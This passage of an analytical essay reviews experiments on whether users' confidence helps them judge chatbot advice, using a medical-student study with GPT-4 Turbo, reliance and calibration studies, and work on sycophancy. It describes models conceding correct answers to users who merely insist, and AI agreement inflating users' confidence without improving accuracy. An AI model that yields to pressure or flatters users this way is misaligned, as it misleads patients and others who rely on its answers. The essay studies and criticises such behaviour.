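A user can suggest an answer without giving any new facts about the patient. A better test would pair each objection that contains no new information with one that does. For example, the woman would insist that it is a strain in one version and report the scan in the other. The score would be how often the model changes its answer when it gets new information minus how often it does so when it gets none. A model that always or never changed its answer would score zero.

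Shapira and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation, with credible sources in place of new facts. Claude Opus 5 scores 27 − 21 = 6 points and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 98 − 78 = 20, so Sonnet 5 yielded more to users but also distinguished better between weak and strong support. If the same held in medicine, Opus 5 would be safer for a patient with a mistaken theory, while a patient with new scan results would be better off with Sonnet 5.

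## The view that users' confidence sorts good answers from bad

The fourth view holds that users' own sense of certainty is a fairly good guide to which advice to take, whereas the other three each find a fault in either the user or the model. The surer people are of an answer, the more likely they are to keep it. If feeling sure usually goes with being right, they will mostly keep right answers and give up wrong ones. The woman with the sore calf would ring the doctor if a pulled muscle was only her best guess, and stay at home if she felt certain. On this view, people who feel certain are right often enough to make that a good habit.

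Users' confidence has to be quite informative for this to work. In the earlier example, the user gets 50 of 100 questions right alone and 80 by always accepting the model's answer. Suppose the user feels sure about 40 of the questions and gets 36 of them right, while the model gets 32 of the same 40. On the other 60, the user gets 14 right and the model gets 48. A user who keeps the sure answers and takes the model's answer on the rest gets 36 + 48 = 84 right.

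Suppose instead that the user gets only 28 of the 40 sure questions right, and 22 of the other 60. The user is still right more often when sure (70% against 37%), but the same habit now scores 28 + 48 = 76, which is worse than copying the model every time. The habit beats copying only if users who feel sure are right more often than the model on those same questions.

Two experiments outside medicine support the claim that people yield more when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants who were more confident in their first answer to a reasoning task were less likely to adopt an AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The analysis was exploratory and adjusted for whether the participant and the AI were right. More confident participants were therefore more likely to keep their answers even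 when those answers were wrong.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of reading a chatbot's advice. People asked for advice more when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. Those who took it wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice, and advice-takers tended to miss that step, so being unsure did not make people check the advice they sought.

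### Medical students and GPT-4 Turbo

The main medical evidence comes from *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* by Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026). They recruited medical students in the fourth or sixth year of a six-year degree in Israel. Each student answered 50 four-option multiple-choice questions on pediatrics and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

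The students then answered all 50 questions again, this time with a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. When a student named a question, the model gave its own answer, in Hebrew, before the student had shared theirs. The student could then argue, ask for an explanation or move on, and did not have to agree. The researchers had told the model not to hesitate to correct a student who was wrong. After each discussion, they gave the model the whole conversation and asked it to answer the question again.

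The main analysis covers 30 students and the 562 questions they chose to discuss, or about 19 each. Sheffer and colleagues compared the party in each pair that was more accurate at the start with the one that was less accurate. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 81.5% for the less accurate party and from 76.8% to 82.7% for the more accurate one.

The smaller of these gains is the more interesting one because copying alone cannot explain it. A weak student can catch up with a better model by copying it, but copying cannot lift either party above the level at which the stronger one started, and here both finished above that level.

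### Students who won the argument

Two of the conversations that Sheffer and colleagues print in full show how the model could gain from talking with a student. In one, a three-month-old girl arrives at hospital in winter with a runny nose, fever, wheezing and low oxygen. The model recommended oxygen, steroids and an inhaled drug that opens the airways. The student replied only that this was wrong. The model apologized and asked why, and the student wrote that viral bronchiolitis, a common chest infection in babies, needs supportive treatment. The model then switched to oxygen alone, which was the correct answer.

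The other conversation is about the order of next steps for a child with a stiff neck and weakness on one side of the face. The model put a brain scan first and antibiotics afterwards. The student, who was right again, objected that antibiotics should start earlier because the symptoms suggested meningitis. The model kept its answer after this objection and again when the student asked what it now thought. After another objection, it conceded that antibiotics should often start immediately but still put the scan first. Finally the student just named the option with antibiotics before the scan, and the model agreed and thanked the student for raising the point.

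Both students held firm and were right, as the view predicts. But the model's last concession came after a message with no new argument. A model that gives way to anyone who insists long enough would have done the same. The conversation ended well because this student happened to know the answer.

In other conversations in the paper, students gave way. One rightly dropped a wrong answer, but another abandoned a correct answer and became more confident. The second case is a problem for the view because a rise in confidence after a mistake would make it harder to correct later.

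### Potential Conversation Synergy

Sheffer and colleagues wanted to know before a conversation how much two parties could gain from it. Their measure, Potential Conversation Synergy (PCS), starts from the answers each party gives alone. It asks how much accuracy the pair could gain if the stronger party took its partner's answer at exactly those confidence levels where the partner is more often right:

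PCS = 100 × Σ_c (*n_c* / *N*) × max(0, *a_P*(*c*) − *a_R*(*c*)).

*R* is the reference party, which had the higher accuracy at the start, and *P* is its partner. The sum runs over *c*, the levels of *R*'s confidence. *N* is the total number of questions, and *n_c* is the number on which *R* had confidence *c*. *a_R*(*c*) and *a_P*(*c*) are the shares of those *n_c* questions that *R* and *P* each answered correctly. At confidence levels where *R* is at least as accurate as *P*, the maximum is zero because *R* should keep its own answer. The result is the gain over *R*'s accuracy, in percentage points.

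In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the partner was more accurate only when the reference party had low confidence. This was the case for 106 of the 561 questions in the calculation. The partner got 67.0% of these right and the reference party 24.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. Treating them as one group gives

100 × (106 / 561) × (0.670 − 0.245) = 8.0 points.

Of the 106 questions, the partner was right on 71 and the reference party on 26. If the reference party had switched to the partner's answer on all 106, it would have gained 45 correct answers out of 561, raising its accuracy from 76.8% to nearly 85%. After the actual conversations, it reached 82.7%.

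PCS is the most anyone could gain by using this confidence alone to choose between the two first answers. A conversation can gain more, since the parties can exchange reasons or reach an answer neither had at first. PCS can also be too high, because the rule chooses the better party at each confidence level after seeing who was right. With few questions at a level, one party may come out ahead by luck.

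The idea has a precedent in research on human groups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, *Wise Teamwork* by Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers links the benefit of discussion to collective calibration, or how well a group's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Groups of students and groups of models

Sheffer and colleagues also studied groups that did not mix people and models. In one experiment, 60 medical students answered 42 two-option questions on internal medicine. The researchers randomly assigned half of the students to discuss the questions in groups of three on WhatsApp and the other half to answer again alone.

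*Knowledge Is More Than Performance* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same paper, reported that scores rose from 75.4% to 85.2% among students who discussed the questions. Scores among those who answered again alone went from 76.6% to 77.3%, so a second look made little difference. These figures leave out seven students whose first answers were not reliably better than guessing. The experiment gives good evidence that discussion itself can help medical students, but no AI took part.

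In two further experiments, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, discussed 200 medical exam questions in pairs or as a group of three. The table gives accuracy for the party that was strongest at the start. The last column shows a variant of PCS that uses both sides' confidence. The accuracy figures in the last three rows come from the paper's first version.

| Who took part | Strongest party before | Strongest party after | PCS, using both sides' confidence |
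|---|---|---|---|
| A student and GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 82.7% | 10.7 |
| Three students | 80.3% | 85.3% | 5.7 |
| Two models | 78.7% | 77.7% | 0.5 |
| Three models | 82.5% | 78.5% | 1.0 |

In the pairs of models, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.0%, so it caught up with its partner much as the students did with GPT-4 Turbo. The stronger model gained nothing. Sheffer and colleagues think this is because the models had learned similar things and made similar mistakes. When one model was unsure, the other was seldom more likely to be right. In a repeat with three weaker models, the stronger model's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 66.8%.

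PCS was higher in the two settings where discussion helped than in the two where it didn't. If two of the four settings have a high PCS and two of the four improve, the same two would do both by chance one time in six. The settings also differed in their questions, answer formats, languages and rules for discussion. Both settings that improved included people, so anything else people bring to a conversation would fit the pattern equally well.

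For the groups of three, PCS measures the possible gain over the majority's first answer. Among the students, it was 2.9 points when calculated from the confidence of whoever disagreed with the other two, and 5.7 points in the variant in the table. The groups beat their initial majority by 6.9 points, which is more than confidence alone could have produced, so the students must have learned something from each other's arguments.

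### Whose confidence did the sorting

Most of Sheffer and colleagues' results about confidence concern the model's confidence, not the user's. When the two parties in a pair disagreed, the stronger one adopted its partner's answer in 47.7% of low-confidence cases and 8.9% of high-confidence cases, judged by its own confidence. GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger party in 26 of the 30 pairs, so these figures mostly describe a model giving way to a student.

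The model's concessions were somewhat selective, as it conceded more on questions where its own answer was less reliable. These students were also often right, unlike the simulated patients in most sycophancy tests.

But the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it each question ten more times in a separate run and counting how often it repeated the answer it had given the student. Low confidence meant that it did so at most four times. In many of these cases, the model must have usually given some other answer and happened to start the chat with a bad one. Asking it several times and taking the most common answer might have fixed some of those errors without the student's help.

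The model's gain, from about 77% to 83%, has a similar weakness. The researchers told the model to keep its replies short during the chat, but to think step by step when giving its final answer. Some of the gain may come from this change in instructions rather than from what the students wrote. A fair test would have the model answer again under the final instructions without seeing the conversation.

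Among the students, the paper's supplement estimates that each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of changing an answer after a disagreement. The effect was statistically significant, even after adjustment for whether the other party had been right. The paper's first version found the weakest effect when three models talked to each other, but the revised version's estimate is largest there. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size evidently depends on how the researchers do the analysis.

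The adjustment matters here for the same reason as in the reasoning task. Students who feel sure are less likely to change their answers, which protects correct answers from bad advice but also keeps good advice from correcting wrong ones. Which effect is larger depends on how often confident students are right compared with the model.

In the supplement, Sheffer and colleagues also recalculated PCS with the questions grouped by the weaker party's confidence, which in most pairs was the student's. PCS fell from 8.0 points to 2.5. A student who knew exactly at which levels of their own confidence to overrule the model could have reached about 79% accuracy, only slightly more than the 77% from always taking the stronger party's answer.

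The weaker party actually finished at 81.5%, so even perfect use of the students' own confidence can't explain how well they did. They must have picked up something else in the conversation. Perhaps they could tell a good explanation from a bad one, or noticed when the model began to back down. This result supports the value of conversation, but not the claim that users' confidence sorts good answers from bad.

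### What the discussions added

Sheffer and colleagues let the students choose which questions to discuss rather than selecting them at random. The students usually chose after seeing the model's opening answer. The next table compares the questions they discussed with those where they only read the model's answer and those where the model never gave one.

| | No answer from the model | Read the model's answer only | Discussed it |
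|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 214 | 774 | 562 |
| Student's average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| Student right at first | 89.7% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Model right at first | not applicable | 90.1% | 75.3% |
| Student and model disagreed at first | not applicable | 23.7% | 63.9% |

The first column is some of the best evidence for the view. When students didn't consult the model, they felt sure and were right nine times out of ten. Their confidence seems to have been a good reason not to ask, although we don't know how the model would have done on those questions.

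Confidence differed much less between the other two columns. Students were only slightly less confident about the questions they discussed than about those where they just read the answer, yet they were right 23 percentage points less often. The main difference was that the model's answer differed from the student's on the discussed questions. Seeing a different answer may have led students to doubt answers they hadn't strongly doubted at first. That is a sensible use of a second opinion, but it doesn't require students to know in advance which of their answers are weak.

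Students who only read the model's answer also improved, from 76.7% to 90.8%. The model was right on 90.1% of these questions, so students could have done almost as well by copying it, and their gain isn't evidence that they were sorting good answers from bad. On the discussed questions, copying the model's opening answers would have raised students' scores from 53.7% to about 75%, so the discussion can account for at most the remaining six or seven points of improvement.

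Even those points may be due to which questions students chose to discuss. Perhaps they discussed a question when they already had good reason to think the model was wrong, and would have kept their answer without the discussion. Only an experiment that randomly assigned some questions to discussion and others to an answer alone could settle this.

We can still check whether the students were doing better than blind acceptance. The accuracy and disagreement figures for the discussed questions imply roughly the following split, if we ignore a few missing answers:

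- both were right on 33% to 36% of the questions;
- only the model was right on 39% to 43%;
- only the student was right on 18% to 21%;
- neither was right on 4% to 7%.

These ranges show how much the students' knowledge differed from the model's. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the student or the model had it would score between 93% and 96%, well above the 75% for the model alone. The students finished at about 82%. If they kept the answers on which both were right, and rarely got a question right when both had begun wrong, the rates at which they accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice must add up to between about 130% and 170%. Accepting all advice would give a total of 100%, so these students did distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

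The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, who argued with a model about puzzles they were unsure of, had a sum of only 94%. Medical training probably accounts for part of the difference. Jones and colleagues also told their model to win the argument, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was free to concede. Wrong advice is much easier to resist when the model withdraws it after two messages. A model that concedes can therefore make users who were right to begin with look like good judges.

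Qualified doctors did about as well as the low end of that range. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Their uptake was 64.3% and their resistance 64.6%, a sum of 129%. The physicians distinguished right advice from wrong to some extent, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The figures don't show whether these were the answers they felt least sure about, which is what the view would predict.

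### How well PCS predicts gains

If PCS measures what makes conversation useful, pairs with a higher PCS should gain more. Sheffer and colleagues tested this in 56 groups from all four experiments. They fitted a line to some of the groups, used it to predict the gain in the others and repeated this with many splits. The cross-validated *R*² was 0.09, which means that knowing a group's PCS reduced the squared prediction error by only 9% compared with guessing the average gain every time.

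That result is weak, but the test was unlikely to produce a strong one. Each student discussed about 19 questions, so a single answer moves the score of a student-model pair by around five points. Sheffer and colleagues estimated that luck with the questions alone would produce a variance of 83 in the pairs' gains. The actual variance was 54, so the gains differed no more than chance would produce, which left almost nothing for PCS to predict within that experiment. A study with several hundred questions per pair would be a better test.

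The researchers also measured PCS but did not change it. To show that differences in knowledge cause the gains, researchers would have to form pairs with a high or low PCS in advance, keep everything else the same and see which pairs improved. For example, they could randomly assign each student a model that makes mistakes in the same subjects as the student or in different ones.

The paper's claims have become more modest. In the first version, Sheffer and colleagues wrote that people and models are "fundamentally rational" and act on their uncertainty accordingly. They called the measure Diversity Gain and reported a value of 7.3 points for the pairs of students and models. In the 2026 revision, they call the tendency to switch at low confidence a possible explanation for the gains and state that the analysis doesn't support a causal conclusion.

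### When the user and the model know different things

Even if confidence sorts answers less well than the view claims, the experiment is good evidence that differences in knowledge matter. A pair can beat its better member only if the other member is right on some of the questions that the better one gets wrong. Sheffer and colleagues note that, in many studies, doctors working with language models did no better than the model alone, and suggest that a lack of such differences may be the reason. But the doctors may equally have known things the model didn't and failed to use them, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study failed to use the AI's correct answers.

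It is hard to tell from general descriptions whether people and models make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that tired doctors make more errors, while models may change their answer when someone reorders the same clinical facts. These differences suggest that each could catch the other's mistakes, but models also learn from text written by people and may pick up the same bad habits of reasoning. For instance, both can settle on a diagnosis too early, though not necessarily in the same cases. The paper therefore argues that hospitals need to test doctors and models on the same cases before assuming that they will complement each other.

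The room for improvement also shrinks as models get better, because PCS can't be larger than the reference party's error rate. GPT-4 Turbo got about a quarter of the discussed questions wrong, so a student who knew the right answers could add a lot. If a model is wrong on 5% of questions, even a perfect partner can add at most five percentage points. The partner also has to be right on those same questions, which are likely to be hard. In the earlier calculation, if the model is right on 95% of the questions the user feels sure about, the user has to be right on more than 95% of them for holding firm to improve accuracy.

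Few people without medical training could manage that on an exam question. The students in the experiment had all completed at least three years of medical school, and their first answers were right on 90% of the questions for which they didn't consult the model. The woman with the sore calf has no such record. She is certain because she has pulled the muscle before, so she knows what a strain feels like but not how a clot would feel different.

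In the experiment, both parties read the same description of the child, so they could differ only in their medical knowledge. A patient also knows her own history and symptoms, which an exam question would always supply, but the model has only what she types. If she has had a scan, or if the swelling began before the flight, she has information that could change the right answer. This may be the most valuable way in which users and models complement each other, but PCS, as Sheffer and colleagues measured it, doesn't capture it.

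Her confidence is a poor guide to using that kind of knowledge. She may be certain that the flight is irrelevant and never mention it, or have only a vague memory of a clot in the family that she ought to mention. It helps her to tell the model the facts, including those that don't fit her theory, and to let its answer depend on them.

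## Whether a user's confidence is a sound guide

When the chatbot contradicts the woman with the sore calf, she has little to go by except how sure she feels, and the four views disagree about whether that is enough. The fourth view holds only if unsure people change their answers more often than sure people, and sure people are right more often. Her confidence must also remain a useful sign of whether she is right during the conversation, because she will use it again afterwards to decide whether to look further. There is good evidence that unsure people change their answers more often. Confidence is only modestly related to being right, and a model's agreement can raise it without making anyone more accurate.

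### Who changes their answer

Sheffer and colleagues found that medical students were more likely to keep answers they felt sure of. In another reliance study, the rate at which people adopted the AI's answer fell from 81.8% to 35.9% as their confidence rose. Both results concern confidence in a single answer. People also have a general opinion of how good they are at a kind of task, and those who overrate themselves may reject advice on every question of that kind.

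*Knowing About Knowing* reported a test of this idea in 2023. Its 249 participants solved multiple-choice logic puzzles in batches of six. They answered each puzzle, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. The AI was right on four of the six puzzles. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the actual score from the estimate and divided participants into three groups by the difference.

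| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Uptake of correct advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The researchers concluded that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. If they are right, this would help explain why users reject good advice.

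However, the grouping could produce much of this pattern by itself. If everyone guessed that they had scored four out of six, those who scored three or fewer would count as overestimating and those who scored five or six as underestimating. People get low scores partly by rejecting right advice and partly by accepting wrong advice, so the "overestimators" would accept less right advice and resist less wrong advice even if nobody's self-image had affected their choices. Something like this seems to have happened, because people who cling to their own answers should be unusually good at resisting wrong advice, but the overestimators resisted it no better than anyone else.

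The second half of the experiment has the same weakness. About half of the participants worked through four puzzles with feedback and explanations of their mistakes, then did a second batch of six. Among the overestimators, uptake rose from 24% to 36% and resistance from 29% to 52%. Among the underestimators, uptake fell from 68% to 45% and resistance from 72% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the feedback may have led underestimators to overrate themselves, or discouraged them from relying on the AI by revealing its mistakes. But people who do unusually well or badly on six puzzles tend to score closer to the average on the next six even without feedback. On the second batch, participants who had received feedback did not differ significantly from the others by the study's own standard. A better test would measure self-assessment on one set of questions and reliance on another.

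### Whether confidence tracks being right

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the probability that the person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

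Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested how well people using ChatGPT judged their own performance on 20 reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. In their first study, 246 Americans had to send at least one message about each problem to ChatGPT-4o, a model now several generations old. They solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. A separate sample of 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, so most of the participants' gain probably came from copying its answers.

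The second study had its own group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Fernandes and colleagues write that using AI leads people to overestimate their performance. Their second study doesn't support this, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, nearly four problems. ChatGPT raised the scores and the estimates by about the same amount. The groups may not be quite comparable, since the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, the paper's title is fair, because participants were no wiser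 about their own performance with AI than without it.

ChatGPT's users were probably overconfident partly because they were confident in ChatGPT. Participants in the first study guessed, on average, that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, about four too many. (The answers vary so widely that some people must have entered numbers above 20, which would have raised this average.) When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies.

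A newer experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), also found little difference between people with and without AI in how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. The AUC for this was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group that had only an AI assistant, a gap that could easily be chance. It could be calculated only for people with both right and wrong answers, a little over half of each group. Participants also underestimated their scores on a six-question test, by 0.9 questions without AI and 0.5 with it, so people do not overrate themselves on every task.

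The figures from the groups without AI, 0.61 and 0.75, matter most for the fourth view, because the woman has to decide whether to yield based on how sure she felt before she asked. Both are better than chance, but neither comes from medical questions.

### The same rule for two users

Suppose two users both follow the rule "yield when unsure." Each disagrees with the model on 20 questions. The user is right on ten of them and the model on the other ten. Each user feels sure about ten of their answers, but the two users aren't sure about the same ten.

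| | Well-calibrated user | Confidently wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right (keeps a right answer) | 8 | 2 |
| Sure and wrong (keeps a wrong answer) | 2 | 8 |
| Unsure and right (gives up a right answer) | 2 | 8 |
| Unsure and wrong (takes a right answer) | 8 | 2 |
| Right in the end | 16 | 4 |

Either user would get ten answers right, whether they always ignored the model or always accepted its answer. By following the rule, the first user gets sixteen right and the second gets four. Both accept exactly half of the model's answers and feel equally sure of themselves, so the second user can't notice the problem without learning which answers were right.

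Most people fall somewhere between these two. Let *h* be the share of a user's right answers that she feels sure of, and *f* the share of her wrong answers that she feels sure of. If she follows the rule, her resistance to wrong advice is *h* and her uptake of correct advice is 1 − *f*, so

uptake + resistance = 1 + *h* − *f*.

The sum is 1.6 for the well-calibrated user and 0.4 for the confidently wrong one. If users can only be sure or unsure, the AUC is half this sum, (1 + *h* − *f*)/2.

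This gives a rough idea of what the measured figures are worth. With an AUC of 0.61, uptake and resistance would add up to about 1.22, for instance 61% each. In the earlier example, in which the user alone gets 50 of 100 questions right and the model gets 80, the score would be

40 + 40 × 0.61 + 10 × 0.61 = 70.5.

With an AUC of 0.75 and rates of 75% each, the score would be 77.5. Both are well above 50, but always accepting the model's answer would score 80. The calculation is approximate, because the AUCs cover all questions, not just those where a user and a model would disagree.

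Confidence of this quality is more useful with a model about as good as the user. On the 20 disputed questions above, rates of 61% would give 12.2 right answers instead of ten. With a much better model, a user should keep only the few answers she is surest of, if any. Confident users may also know enough to recognize a bad argument, since true answers had an advantage in Jones and colleagues' conversations mainly with people who felt sure at the start.

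The woman with the sore calf could easily be the second kind of user, since a clot might feel just like a strain to her.

### What the model's answer does to confidence

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a voice assistant has more influence when it sounds human. The researchers recruited 81 people, mostly through their personal networks, and 85% were under 35. Each participant read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After hearing a spoken recommendation, they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

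The study used no AI model. Instead, the researchers had written a recommendation for every possible diagnosis. A program sorted each participant's eight cases into four pairs and randomly chose one case in each pair for the supposed AI to agree with the participant and the other for it to disagree. Each participant heard four agreements and four disagreements, for a total of 648 trials across all participants.

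| | AI confirmed the diagnosis | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Confidence was 1.01 points higher after confirmation than after contradiction (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.15). Participants found one voice clearly more human than the other, but the difference had no detectable effect on any of the results.

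Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the direction of the advice rather than its accuracy. The cases in which the AI confirmed a participant's diagnosis support this well. The AI agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence about the illness. Participants kept 320 of 324 diagnoses in these cases, so the share they got right could hardly have changed, yet their confidence rose by almost a full point.

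We can learn less from the contradicted cases. The researchers did not count any diagnosis as correct, so they could not compare how often people accepted right and wrong advice. If participants had switched in 60% of cases when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong, the researchers would still have reported a single figure. They built each case from the symptoms of one disease in a public dataset and have published their results, so someone could make a comparison. It would be rough, because no clinician checked the cases and the dataset is artificial.

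Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also see confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs. They argue that an unbiased person's confidence would fall after contradiction about as much as it rose after confirmation. This argument overlooks people who switch diagnoses, because their second confidence rating is for the new diagnosis.

Imagine a participant who is 50% sure of her first choice and thinks each of the other two has a 25% chance. She believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and that its errors fall equally on the two wrong options. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to

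(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 82%.

If it names another diagnosis, she should switch to that one, with a confidence of

(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 61%.

Although she has no bias, she ends up more confident either way, and the gain is much larger after agreement. Similarly, the participants who switched rated their new diagnosis 0.24 points higher than their old one.

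The evidence for bias is better among participants who kept their diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. If the woman in the calculation had been 80% sure at first, and had split the other 20% equally among the alternatives, agreement should have raised her confidence to 95% and disagreement should have lowered it to 59%. The drop would be larger than the rise, yet these participants lost much less confidence than others gained when the AI agreed with them. Perhaps they took disagreement less seriously than agreement, but they may also have been the people with the lowest opinion of the AI.

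A chatbot's agreement may also discourage users from checking its answer. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers can remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to examine them. Users' quick decisions after confirmation fit this account, but they could also be quick because repeating a choice takes less time than weighing a new one.

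### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to use a chatbot, unlike the voice experiment, where people could neither ask for advice nor ignore it. They tested what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions suggest a quick but wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others, and participants consulted it on more than half of the trials.

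In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. By these figures, a chatbot would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, the point at which the gains and losses cancel out (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for right answers and told how they had done.

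In Shaw and Nave's study, people who used the chatbot were also more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. But participants chose when to consult it, so those who did may already have differed from the others in confidence. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, participants' average confidence in their wrong answers was 83 with ChatGPT and 73 without AI. Someone who double-checks only when she feels less than 80% sure would therefore miss more of her errors when using a chatbot.

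The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people in these experiments accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That rate doesn't show that they accepted the answers without thinking, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would give the same wrong answer as someone who copied it unread. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a reasoning test followed the chatbot more, which is some indirect evidence of low effort. A direct test would have to record what people did before accepting an answer, such as how long they read it or whether they asked a question.

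### When patients judge their own calibration

People who use AI for their own symptoms often believe it improves their judgment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports this as one of the main results of 48 interviews and a survey of 546 people in China. All survey respondents had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the previous six months. They averaged 3.79 out of 5 on a scale of "calibrated illness appraisal," and those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations tended to score higher (*r* = 0.55).

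This differs from calibration in the usual sense. The scale consists of five self-report statements, on matters such as judging how serious symptoms are and worrying less about minor ones, and nobody compared the answers with a diagnosis. If a chatbot had wrongly told the woman that she had only strained a muscle, she would feel calmer and might well report that it had helped her judge her symptoms sensibly. The correlation is also weak evidence that good explanations improve judgment, since people who like AI would probably rate both highly.

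The interviews are more informative because participants described AI moving them in opposite directions. One participant with health worries said, "I stopped imagining the worst." Another had assumed that a problem would go away by itself, but changed their mind when the AI advised against delay and recommended treatment at a major hospital. Better calibration would produce both kinds of change, but so would an AI that gave everyone similar advice, because it would calm those who had feared something worse and alarm those who had expected nothing. The researchers relied on participants' memories, so we can't tell whether the first participant was right to stop worrying.

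Agreement seems to have affected trust here too. Several interviewees became more confident in a doctor whose diagnosis matched the AI's. One participant's doctor recommended a breast examination for pain that the AI said could be shingles. After a second doctor supported the AI's explanation, the participant lost trust in the first. But a doctor who rules out a more serious illness first may be acting sensibly even if the AI's guess turns out to be right.

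### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments combined medical questions, lay patients, a current model and a known right answer. In a trial that did, researchers could first ask patients what they thought was wrong, what they planned to do and how sure they were. They would then randomly assign the chatbot to defend a correct answer or a wrong one, regardless of what the patient believed. After the conversation, patients would give their answer and their confidence again. Some patients would skip the first questions, to test whether stating an answer makes people more reluctant to change it.

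Researchers can't let sick people leave with wrong advice. They could use written cases with known outcomes, or they could recruit patients waiting to see a doctor and correct any wrong advice before the patients left. These patients would have real symptoms and something at stake, but they have already decided to seek care, so researchers would still need written cases to study that decision. The wrong answers shown to participants should be mistakes that a current model has made, because errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot.

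The trial would measure uptake and resistance at each level of initial confidence. The researchers would then have to weight these rates by how often the model is wrong in actual use to find out whether yielding when unsure is a good rule. A trial in which the model was wrong half the time would make holding out look much wiser than it is with a model that is wrong once in 20 answers. The second confidence rating would test the other half of the fourth view. If patients' confidence rose as much after they accepted a wrong answer as after they accepted a right one, they could no longer use it to judge when to seek another opinion.

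## Whether an agreeable model changes what people decide

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people became surer of a diagnosis when a supposed AI agreed with it, but feeling surer need not change what they do. If the woman with the sore calf was going to rest her leg anyway, a chatbot that agrees with her changes nothing. Its agreement does harm if she would otherwise have changed her mind, or if it encourages her to go for another run. In the largest experiment on the question, a chatbot that favored people's first inclinations still drew their choices away from those inclinations, though many researchers expect agreement to reinforce them.

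### Conflicts with friends and family

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) makes the best-known case that sycophancy causes harm. The team first measured social sycophancy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025 by counting how often a reply endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

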